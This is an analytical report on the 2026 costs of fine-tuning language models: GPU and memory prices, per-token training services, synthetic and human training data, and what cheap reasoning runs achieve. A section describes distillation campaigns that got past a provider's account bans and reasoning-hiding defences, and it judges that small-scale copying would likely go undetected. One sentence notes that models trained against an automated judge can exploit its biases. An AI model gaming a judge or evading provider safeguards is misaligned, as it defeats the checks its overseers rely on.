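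Contract prices, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately, respond much faster. A one-year contract for eight H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour costs about $165,000, and providers typically want a quarter of that in advance. The contract price is a good measure of what hosting companies pay for computing, but it isn't available to someone who needs a GPU for one evening.

H100 rents rose, although most observers had expected them to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors came into use. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the rise. Companies needed more processors to run models, including open-weight ones such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, and AI laboratories renewed their contracts instead of releasing the machines. Memory chips also became so expensive that server makers raised their prices steeply, and some operators postponed or dropped new data centres.

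SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells data about them, so it mainly sees the market for large clusters. When it looked for 64 GPUs at once, half the providers it asked had nothing left. A single GPU is easier to find. In July 2026 the hosting company Beam offered an A100, the older GPU on which Stanford trained Alpaca, for $1.30 an hour, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* by Beam employee Huynh (2026).

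### Hardware prices or better methods?

Lower H100 rents account for only a small part of the drop in fine-tuning costs. The midpoint of one-year contract prices fell by about a fifth, from $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $2.40 in April 2026. At its lowest, in October 2025, it was 44% below the early 2023 level. A100 rents have probably fallen more. Alpaca's 24 GPU-hours on A100s cost just under $100, or about $4 each, and would cost $31 at Beam's price.

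LoRA and QLoRA saved less money than their effect on memory suggests. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 GB of memory, which in practice means two servers with eight H100s each. The two servers cost $48.80 an hour at the early 2023 contract price. QLoRA fits the same model onto one H100, which cost $2.40 an hour in April 2026. If LoRA needs two-thirds of the computing, the single H100 takes about 11 hours, at a total of about $26, to match an hour of full fine-tuning on the two servers. This estimate ignores the time spent exchanging data between the servers and expanding QLoRA's 4-bit weights. The total bill has fallen by a little under half, and more of that saving comes from LoRA than from lower rents. The bigger change is that the user now needs to find one processor instead of sixteen.

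That leaves most of the fall unexplained, and the use of less training data accounts for much of it. In spring 2023, when GPU rents had barely changed, Dettmers and colleagues trained the largest Guanaco in as many GPU-hours as the much smaller Alpaca, using about a sixth as many examples. AlpacaFarm's result with 10,000 examples suggests that Stanford could also have saved most of Alpaca's training time. Base models have also improved, at their developers' expense. Rising rents have pushed up the cost of a run since October 2025, so any saving since then must have come from methods, data or better base models.

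### Consumer cards and the memory shortage

Someone with a suitable graphics card at home pays only for electricity, but the cards have become much more expensive. TechSpot (2026) looks for the cheapest new card in stock in each of ten countries. These are its US prices.

| Card | Memory | Launch price | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 9060 XT | 16 GB | $349 | $400 | $460 |
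| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $500 | $730 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,400 | $1,550 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $3,500 | $4,900 |

According to Unsloth's minimum memory requirements, QLoRA can train a 14-billion-parameter model on a GPU with 16 GB of memory and a 32-billion-parameter model on one with 32 GB. Faster 16 GB cards reduce training time but don't fit a larger model.

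GPU prices rose again in the autumn, by 35% across all cards in three months according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). The RTX 5080 reached $1,999, the launch price of the RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, and the few RTX 5090s still on sale cost up to $12,000. After new stock arrived, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported prices from $6,599. A Russian report of 14 November, *GeForce RTX 5090 снова появились в продаже в США* (2026), gives $6,250 for the cheapest, still more than three times the launch price.

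Graphics cards have become more expensive mainly because of a shortage of memory chips. Tom's Hardware reports that manufacturers have moved production from graphics-card memory to the more profitable kind used in AI data centres. TechSpot found that prices generally rose more for Nvidia cards with more memory. In August the 8 GB cards cost about $120 to $150 more than at launch, the 12 GB card $250 more, and two of the 16 GB cards about $300 more. The RTX 5080, which also has 16 GB, cost $550 more, so memory can't be the only reason. The 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti cost about 50% more than the 8 GB version.

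This hurts people who fine-tune models, because memory determines which models they can train. Keeping the model in main memory, as Soup does, avoids the need for a large graphics card, but the shortage affects main memory too. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the standard main memory in new PCs, were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026.

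Older second-hand cards offer the most memory for the money. Local AI Master's *Used GPU Buying Guide for AI* (2026) put a used RTX 3090, which has 24 GB, at around $720 in April. That is $30 per gigabyte, compared with $46 for a new RTX 5060 Ti in August and $195 for an RTX 5090 in November. The $720 is one buyer's figure, and the price has probably risen since April, because second-hand prices tend to follow new ones. In October 2023 an RTX 4090 sold for an average of $1,704 on eBay and cost $1,649 in shops, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). In autumn 2026 Newegg offered a refurbished RTX 5090 for $8,899, well above the price of the cheapest new one.

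Professional cards have become more expensive too. Wccftech (2026) reports a price of $13,250 for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, up more than 50%. The card has 96 GB of memory, which is ample for QLoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model, and it costs less per gigabyte than an RTX 5090.

### Training by the token

Thinking Machines, which published *LoRA Without Regret*, also sells training as a service. Users of its product Tinker write a short program that loads their data and specifies how to score the model's output, as if they were working on one machine. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes how Tinker divides the model and the data among many machines. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it also recovers from errors during a run without the user's help. When the service opened in October 2025, it offered Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. In December it added Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the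 Chinese company Moonshot (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Thinking Machines' *What's new* now lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Tinker can be cheap largely because it trains only LoRA adapters. The base model stays unchanged, so one copy in GPU memory can serve many customers, each with their own adapter. A trillion-parameter model fills most of a server even at 4 bits per weight, so sharing it greatly reduces the cost for somebody who needs only an hour of training. Customers can download their adapters afterwards and use them elsewhere.

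Tinker charges per million tokens, with separate rates for reading a prompt, generating text and training. Customers pay nothing while they fix their program or wait for data, but they would pay for that time on a rented GPU.

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* explains that the rates for mixture-of-experts models depend on their active parameters, the ones used for each token. Training on a million tokens costs $4.84 for Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token, and $4.10 for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all 27 billion. Kimi K2.6 therefore costs only 18% more to train, despite having 37 times as many parameters.

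The actual rates are only loosely proportional to the number of active parameters, although an older page, Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup*, says that the cost is proportional. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 17 billion parameters per token, about half as many as Kimi K2.6, and costs $6.60. Its standard rate allows texts twice as long as Kimi K2.6's does, which may explain part of the difference. Longer texts also cost more for the same model, and raising the limit for Kimi K2.6 from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens brings the training rate to $15.40.

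On 17 July 2026 Thinking Machines raised its prices, citing the cost of computing. Huynh puts the typical increase at about 10% for training and 50% for generating text and reading prompts. Some models went up by more, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which rose by 42% for training and 91% for generation. Sundial's *Tinker Training Cost Calculator*, which copied the rates in January, matches Huynh's old prices for both OpenAI and Qwen models, so those prices had been stable for at least half a year. It also lists $2.93 for training Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model. The largest models have become cheap to train compared with owning a server, but they cost more on Tinker in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year.

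Customers also depend on the company to keep offering the models they use. In June 2026 Thinking Machines withdrew all its Llama models and several from the Qwen3 family. Anyone who had downloaded those weights could still train them elsewhere.

### Fifty million tokens

Suppose that somebody has 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, which is long enough for detailed reasoning, and trains on all of them five times:

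*1,000 × 10,000 × 5 = 50 million tokens*

The table uses Thinking Machines' rates from autumn 2026. For models the company already offered in July, these rates have not changed since the July increase.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Rate per million tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.737 | $37 |
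| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | $1.177 | $59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.103 | $205 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $4.84 | $242 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $1,600 |

At these prices, the final training run for a trillion-parameter model costs less than half of what Stanford spent on Alpaca's data and training. These figures exclude the cost of the examples, testing and any failed runs. Failed runs needn't add much to the cost for a small model. Huynh cites a published tutorial in which training Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples used about $25 of credit, including failed runs. New customers got $150 of free credit, which would pay for six of the $22 runs.

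For small models, renting a GPU can be cheaper still. Huynh estimates that an A100 trains an eight-billion-parameter model with LoRA at 14 million tokens an hour. At that speed, the 50 million tokens would take about three and a half hours and cost less than $5. His employer rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker, but he calls the speed conservative. He says renting becomes cheaper once the GPU is busy about 40% to 50% of the time, though by his own figures the threshold for this model is nearer 21%. Someone who has to write and debug the training program first could easily keep the GPU busy for less time than that.

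Buying a card saves money only for people who train often. In November, an RTX 5090 cost about as much as 280 of the $22 runs. Soup's laptop, at 119.6 tokens a second, would need almost five days to process the same number of tokens as one of those runs, if its 4 GB card could handle such long examples.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In reinforcement learning, the customer also pays for the answers the model generates. For Qwen3-8B, generating a million tokens costs $0.60 and training on them costs another $0.44.

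One pass of reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, with 16 answers to each as for R1, produces 160 million tokens if every answer is 10,000 tokens long. At $1.04 per million tokens, that costs $166. One supervised pass through 1,000 examples of the same length costs $4.40. For Kimi K2.6, the reinforcement learning pass would cost about $1,650, and five passes more than $8,000. These figures omit the prompts, which are short in comparison. The cost is proportional to the length of the answers, so mathematics problems with brief solutions are much cheaper to train on than tasks that need long reasoning.

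The July price increase affected this kind of training most. The combined rate for Qwen3-8B rose 30%, from $0.80 to $1.04, while the cost of supervised training rose 10%.

Runs can also fail halfway, after the customer has already paid for all the text generated so far. Thinking Machines warns that reinforcement learning can become unstable when the model generating the answers differs from the one being trained. The two can differ because the software keeps generating answers with an older version while it updates the new one. Even with the same weights, they can differ because the programs that run them calculate slightly differently. In autumn 2026 the company offered StableReinforce, a method that kept runs stable in its own tests, though it still described the feature as an early version.

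### Running a trillion-parameter model

Running a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 can soon cost more than the $242 spent training it. The cheapest way to get a few answers is through Tinker, which charges $2.205 per million prompt tokens and $5.49 per million answer tokens, enough for a thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each. Huynh considers these rates suitable for testing a model but not for serving many users, and Tinker's own service for regular use covers only Thinking Machines' Inkling models. The unmodified Kimi K2.6 is cheaper to use, at $0.68 per million prompt tokens and $3.41 per million answer tokens, according to VePrompts' price list *MoonshotAI*.

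Someone who has more work for the model, or who doesn't want a hosting company to see that work, could rent a whole server. Kimi K2.6 fits on eight H100s at 4 bits per weight. At the March contract price, the server costs $18.80 an hour, or about $13,700 a month, which is 57 times as much as the training run. This is cheaper than Tinker only if the model generates more than about 3.4 million tokens an hour. On-demand rental avoids the one-year commitment but would cost $24 an hour at $3 per GPU, and SemiAnalysis reports that some of the largest providers no longer rent out single servers.

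Someone who buys the hardware doesn't need a provider. Six RTX PRO 6000 cards, at about $80,000, or seventeen RTX 5090s, at about $106,000, would have enough memory. Neither price includes the computers to put the cards in. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B would run on any of the gaming cards in the price table above.

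## Where does the training data come from, and which data are still expensive?

The $22 cost of the Qwen3-8B run does not include the 1,000 long examples it used. Training data used to cost more than the training itself. Stanford spent about five times as much on Alpaca's data as on its training. A much stronger open-weight model can now write 1,000 long examples for about $6, but examples that only a human expert can write still cost thousands of times more.

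### How a model writes training examples

Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca's data, turns a few human-written examples into tens of thousands by showing a teacher model eight instructions at a time and asking for more. Wang and colleagues took six of the eight from their handwritten pool and, to add variety, two from the model's earlier output.

The model then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. This worked badly for classification tasks. When the instruction was to find grammatical errors, for example, the model mostly wrote sentences that had none. So for these tasks, the program had the model list the possible answers first and then write an input to match each one.

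Finally, the program rejected any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against an existing one on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two texts share the same words in the same order. It also removed tasks about images, exact duplicates, identical inputs with different answers, and answers that just repeated the input. None of these filters checks whether an answer is true, which helps explain why so many of the generated examples were faulty.

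Even so, when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on data it had generated, its score on 119 unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's instruction-tuned version, trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have. Since it couldn't learn new facts from its own writing, the gain must have come from learning to follow instructions. Stanford used a stronger model to generate Alpaca's training data, which gave Alpaca better answers to copy.

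### What $500 of text costs now

Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing* lists the Text-Davinci models at $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. The charge covered prompts as well as answers, according to *Prices of API GPT-3 Davinci-003 unclear after use*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Alpaca's data budget therefore bought at most:

*$500 ÷ $0.02 × 1,000 = 25 million tokens*

That is about 480 tokens for each of the 52,000 examples, including a share of the prompts. The table reprices those 25 million tokens. The price of gpt-3.5-turbo relative to text-davinci-003 comes from Willison's *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*. The DeepSeek prices come from Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026), and the last two from *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Where prompts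 and answers have different prices, the total cost depends on the mix, so the table gives a range or an upper limit.

| Teacher | Price per million tokens | 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | $20 | $500 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | $2 | $50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 prompts, $0.60 answers | $4–15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 prompts, $1.20 answers | $8–30 |
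| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 answers | Up to $500 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 answers | Up to $625 |

Even at the time, Stanford could have saved most of the $500 it spent generating Alpaca's training data, because OpenAI launched the cheaper gpt-3.5-turbo days before Alpaca came out. OpenAI now charges as much per token for GPT-5.6 Sol's answers as it did for those of text-davinci-003, the model Stanford used. Generated data has become cheap because a much less expensive model is now good enough to produce it.

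Examples have also become longer. A set of 52,000 answers with detailed reasoning, at 10,000 tokens each, comes to 520 million tokens and now costs $312 from DeepSeek at off-peak rates. That is less than Stanford's data budget for the same number of examples, and the new examples are about 20 times as long.

### Examples and teachers that cost nothing

Many people don't need to generate any data, because others have published theirs. OpenR1-Math-220k, which Hugging Face released in 2025, has about 220,000 mathematics problems with reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. OpenThoughts3-1.2M, also from 2025, has 1.2 million questions in mathematics, coding and science, with answers from Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The Allen Institute for AI published the 939,344 examples behind its Tülu 3 models under a licence that requires only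 attribution, though some parts have their own conditions. If the answers in OpenThoughts3 average 10,000 tokens, regenerating them at DeepSeek's off-peak price would cost about $7,200.

Alpaca's data came with more restrictions. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. Using an open-weight teacher model with a permissive licence avoids that problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the MIT licence, according to Franzen, so anyone can download it and use it commercially. At 4 bits per weight, its 552 billion parameters take up about 276 GB and fit on the eight-H100 server that costs $18.80 an hour. Few people need to rent one, since other companies also host DeepSeek's models. Some have undercut DeepSeek's prices in the past, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter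 than ever*.

Downloaded weights also protect the user from changes to a hosted service. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash and announced that it would redirect requests for the larger V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash. These changes would have replaced the teacher model for someone halfway through generating a dataset on the hosted service.

V4.1-Flash is a better teacher for mathematics and coding than for obscure facts. By DeepSeek's own measurement, the October revision scored 77.0 on DeepSWE, a software development test, compared with 74.0 for Claude Opus 5. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, however, the model scores 45, while the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58. Tom's Hardware reports that V4.1-Flash answered only 43% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge and tended to make up an answer when it didn't know one. A trainer can discard wrong answers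 in mathematics or coding by checking the result or running the program, but a false statement about an obscure subject would pass every filter in Self-Instruct.

### Questions without example answers

Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher model's answers when a program can check the student model's answers. Checking a mathematics problem requires only the correct final result, and checking a programming task requires a set of tests. Public collections contain many mathematics problems with answers and programming tasks with tests.

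This saving on data increases the cost of computing. Buying 1,000 long answers from DeepSeek and training Qwen3-8B on them five times costs about $28. One pass of reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, with 16 long attempts at each, costs $166 on Tinker. So for a small budget, copying a good teacher is usually cheaper. Reinforcement learning is more useful when no available teacher does the task well enough, provided the student already sometimes succeeds.

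New questions can be scarce too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), competitors used its Claude models to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, as well as answers for their own models to copy.

### What the owners of closed teachers do about copying

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their output to train competing models. Distillation isn't illegal, so these terms work mainly as a contract with the account holder, and they have had limited force. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers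 from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Later projects can reuse such a dataset without querying the original model again.

Companies also hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic describes this reasoning as the most valuable data for distillation. Hiding it is only a partial defence, since Anthropic found that DeepSeek had given Claude finished answers and asked it to write reasoning that might have led to them. The reconstructed reasoning may not match the original, but it can still be used for training.

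Account bans failed to stop large campaigns at first. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In a letter to Congress that month, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying reasoning to longer procedures that also clean the data and train on preferences.

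By October, Anthropic was claiming much more success. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. These methods limit the movement of reasoning data between accounts and use an automatic classifier to block attempts to extract it. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start, and now bills for certain blocked requests. It says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. But Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the evidence comes from internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will last. The estimate would also miss any campaign that nobody detected.

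NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. The agencies also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, but some of their evidence can't be right as written. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

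These defences target campaigns far larger than a small actor needs. The campaigns Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so one or two accounts could have supplied 1,000 examples. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by the huge volume of similar requests across coordinated accounts, and a thousand varied questions from one customer would probably look like ordinary use. The hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle, but anyone running an open-weight teacher can read all of its reasoning.

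Better defences could still affect small actors indirectly by slowing the improvement of open-weight teachers. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop its open-weight GLM-5.3. If open-weight developers depend on data from American models as heavily as American officials believe, limiting their access will make future teachers improve more slowly, but those already released will remain available.

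### Data that people still have to make

A teacher model can't write good examples of something it doesn't know. Much expert skill, such as how an experienced technician notices that an experiment is going wrong, has never been written down, so it is largely absent from models' training text. To collect it, somebody has to record experts at work or pay them to explain their decisions. Even at the $21 an hour that AlpacaFarm paid its crowdworkers, 1,000 examples that take an hour each would cost $21,000. Specialists charge more, and the trainer may need a second specialist to check the first one's answers.

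Realistic task environments are expensive for a different reason. An environment is software in which a model can practise a job, such as a copy of a company's accounting system with invoices to process. Somebody has to build the system, fill it with plausible records, and write a check for success that can't be passed by taking shortcuts. The software also has to reset to the same state for every attempt, which would mean 16 times per task with R1's method. A public collection of programming tasks may already include most of this, but a copy of an unusual industrial system has to be built from scratch.

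Anthropic's February report suggests that this kind of data is scarce even for large companies. MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, collected examples of Claude carrying out a series of actions in coding and tool use. Moonshot looked for similar material, including examples of a model operating a computer. A recorded series of actions shows a student model what to do in one case, but doesn't give it an environment for trying alternatives.

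Tests can show that code works, but no simple test can establish that a legal argument is persuasive or a business plan is sound. People or automated judges can compare such answers, as they did in AlpacaFarm. A model can also mark answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to do this. Automated marking is cheap but not necessarily accurate. A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's biases, such as GPT-4's bias toward whichever answer came first. Someone who knows the subject still has to write good criteria and check that the judge applies them properly.

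### Is data or computing the tighter limit?

Whether a small actor is now limited more by data or by computing depends on where the data comes from. The table compares the cost of 1,000 examples with the cost of training Qwen3-8B on them. Generated answers are 10,000 tokens long, and supervised training makes five passes. The human examples would be shorter, so training on them would cost at most $22.

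| Source of the data | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | $0 | $22 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $6 | $22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 | $22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $250 | $22 |
| People, one hour per example at $21 | $21,000 | Up to $22 |
| Public questions with checkable answers, one pass of reinforcement learning | $0 | $166 |

With public data or an open-weight teacher, computing costs more than data, so the claim is false. The gap is wider for a larger student such as Kimi K2.6, which costs $242 to train. For a small model, discarding poor examples could make data cost more than computing. If only one generated answer in ten is worth keeping, the data cost rises from $6 to $60, though that is still a small sum.

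Training data are still expensive when the trainer wants a closed model's answers, and far more so when people have to write the examples. A small actor can cheaply bring a model closer to an open-weight teacher model's performance in mathematics or coding. But if no available model has a skill and no program can check for it, renting more processors won't supply the missing examples.

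## What do the cheapest runs add to a model's abilities?

A cheap training run may only make a model sound better. In spring 2023, after Alpaca, many developers believed they could copy ChatGPT's abilities by training open-weight models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief and found that the copies picked up ChatGPT's style but very little of its knowledge. Since early 2025, training models to write out long solutions has brought much larger gains on mathematics tests, in some runs for a tenth of what Alpaca cost. Researchers still disagree about how much of that gain is new ability.

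### Copies of ChatGPT

Gudibande's team, at the University of California, Berkeley, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. The training data cost nothing, because people had already posted ChatGPT's answers online: about 50,000 conversations on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers in a published dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The team varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

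The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with fixed answers, the same models did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. This held for MMLU, the coding test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
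|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix did change the style of the answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example about machine learning, the copy produced the same kind of confident numbered list as ChatGPT, but its content was completely wrong, which crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss.

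Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model improves ability far more than additional imitation data does. But the last row of the table shows that narrow imitation worked, since 6,000 examples of the right kind closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT. Their critique therefore applies to attempts to copy everything at once onto a weak base model, and doesn't rule out a cheap gain in one skill on a strong one.

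### s1: a thousand worked solutions

In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, most of them mathematical, each with a long written-out solution. The team included Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers.

They started with 59,029 questions from mathematics competitions, science olympiads, Stanford's doctoral exam in statistics and other collections. A Gemini model from Google wrote the reasoning and answer for each. The team then selected the questions by three criteria:

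- For quality, they dropped questions where the request to Gemini had failed or the text was badly formatted.
- For difficulty, they had two Qwen2.5 models attempt every question, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the marker, and dropped any question that either model solved.
- For diversity, they had Claude sort the rest by subject. A program then picked a subject at random, took one question from it with a preference for long reasoning, and repeated this until it had 1,000.

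Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours.

The team also controlled how long the finished model reasoned, using a technique they call budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a marker when it stops thinking and is about to answer. The software can insert this marker early to shorten the reasoning, or replace it with the word "Wait" to lengthen it. After "Wait", the model keeps reasoning, often rechecking its work and correcting a mistake.

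| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After training, with longer reasoning | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The paper's claim that s1 beats o1-preview "by up to 27%" is a relative figure for AIME, where the difference is 12 percentage points. On the science questions, which depend more on knowledge, o1-preview stayed well ahead. That fits the pattern in the Berkeley results, though s1 gained 8 to 11 points in science, far more than the broad ChatGPT copies gained on any test.

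To test whether the selection mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other subsets. A random 1,000 questions gave 36.7% on AIME, the 1,000 with the longest reasoning gave 33.3%, and 1,000 chosen only for diversity gave 26.7%, no better than before training. On MATH500 every subset reached at least 90%, so careful selection made little difference there. Training on all 59,000 questions took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as much computing as the selected set, and gave 53.3% on AIME. AIME has 30 questions a year, so this was one more correct answer than the selected set gave. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse than the selected set to 20 points better, too wide to show that the extra data was useless.

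The evidence that adding "Wait" helps is weaker. Adding it twice raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, again a difference of one question, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" left the score unchanged. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later attributed the apparent benefit of longer reasoning mainly, and perhaps entirely, to the other half of the technique, which limits how long the model can reason. A model that has to stop early scores badly, so relaxing the limit raises its score, up to what it would have achieved with no limit.

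Press reports put the cost of s1 at under $50. That more than covers the final run, which would cost $21 for 7 GPU-hours at $3 each. But it leaves out Gemini's solutions to 59,029 questions, the attempts by the two Qwen models and Claude's marking. The solutions alone would cost about $350 today at DeepSeek's off-peak price, assuming 10,000 tokens each. The press figure also leaves out the comparison runs. The one on the full dataset would cost about $1,180 at the same hourly rate. As with Alpaca, somebody who downloads the published 1,000 examples avoids these costs and pays only for the 7 GPU-hours.

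### Other low-cost reasoning runs

Several other groups published cheap reasoning models within a few months of DeepSeek's R1. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method behind R1-Zero to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* reports that the three-billion-parameter model learned to search for solutions and check them. This shows that the method works on a small scale, but learning to play Countdown doesn't make a model generally better at reasoning.

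NovaSky, also from Berkeley, built *Sky-T1* (2025) by supervised fine-tuning of s1's base model on solutions from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. Training took 19 hours on eight H100s.

Three more projects used reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR on 40,000 problems for 3,800 A100-hours, letting the model write longer answers in each stage. According to the model's page, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, AIME accuracy rose from 22.9% to 33% in the first stage and to 43% in the second. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, limited themselves to 7,000 problems and 24 hours on four A40 processors to train their Open-RS models. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, reused the data from these projects but trained only a LoRA adapter on two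 processors.

In 2026, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* went further by dropping most of the reinforcement learning. Its method, ReasonMaxxer, has the base model answer 150 mathematics problems 20 times each and keeps 50 problems that the model gets right only sometimes. It then finds the points in each answer where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, and trains a LoRA adapter to prefer the choices that led to correct answers. All the answers are generated before training begins. The paper reports that on six mathematics tests, in three model families, ReasonMaxxer matches or beats models trained with reinforcement learning. It estimates that those reinforcement-learning models cost between $42 and $103,000 to train.

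The projects reported the scores in the table themselves, so differences in how they tested affect comparisons between rows. The cost of ReasonMaxxer is calculated from Tinker's rates for Qwen3-8B, assuming answers of 10,000 tokens and one training pass.

| Run | Base model | Method | Cost | Gain | What the cost omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero, 2025 | Qwen2.5, 3B | Reinforcement learning | $30 | Learns one number game | Exploratory runs, labour |
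| s1, 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, 1,000 examples | Under $50 | AIME 2024: 26.7% to 50.0% | Teacher's solutions, selection, comparison runs |
| Sky-T1, 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised | $450 | AIME 2024: 16.7% to 43.3% | Teacher's solutions, labour |
| DeepScaleR, 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | $4,500 | AIME 2024: 28.8% to 43.1% | Exploratory runs, labour |
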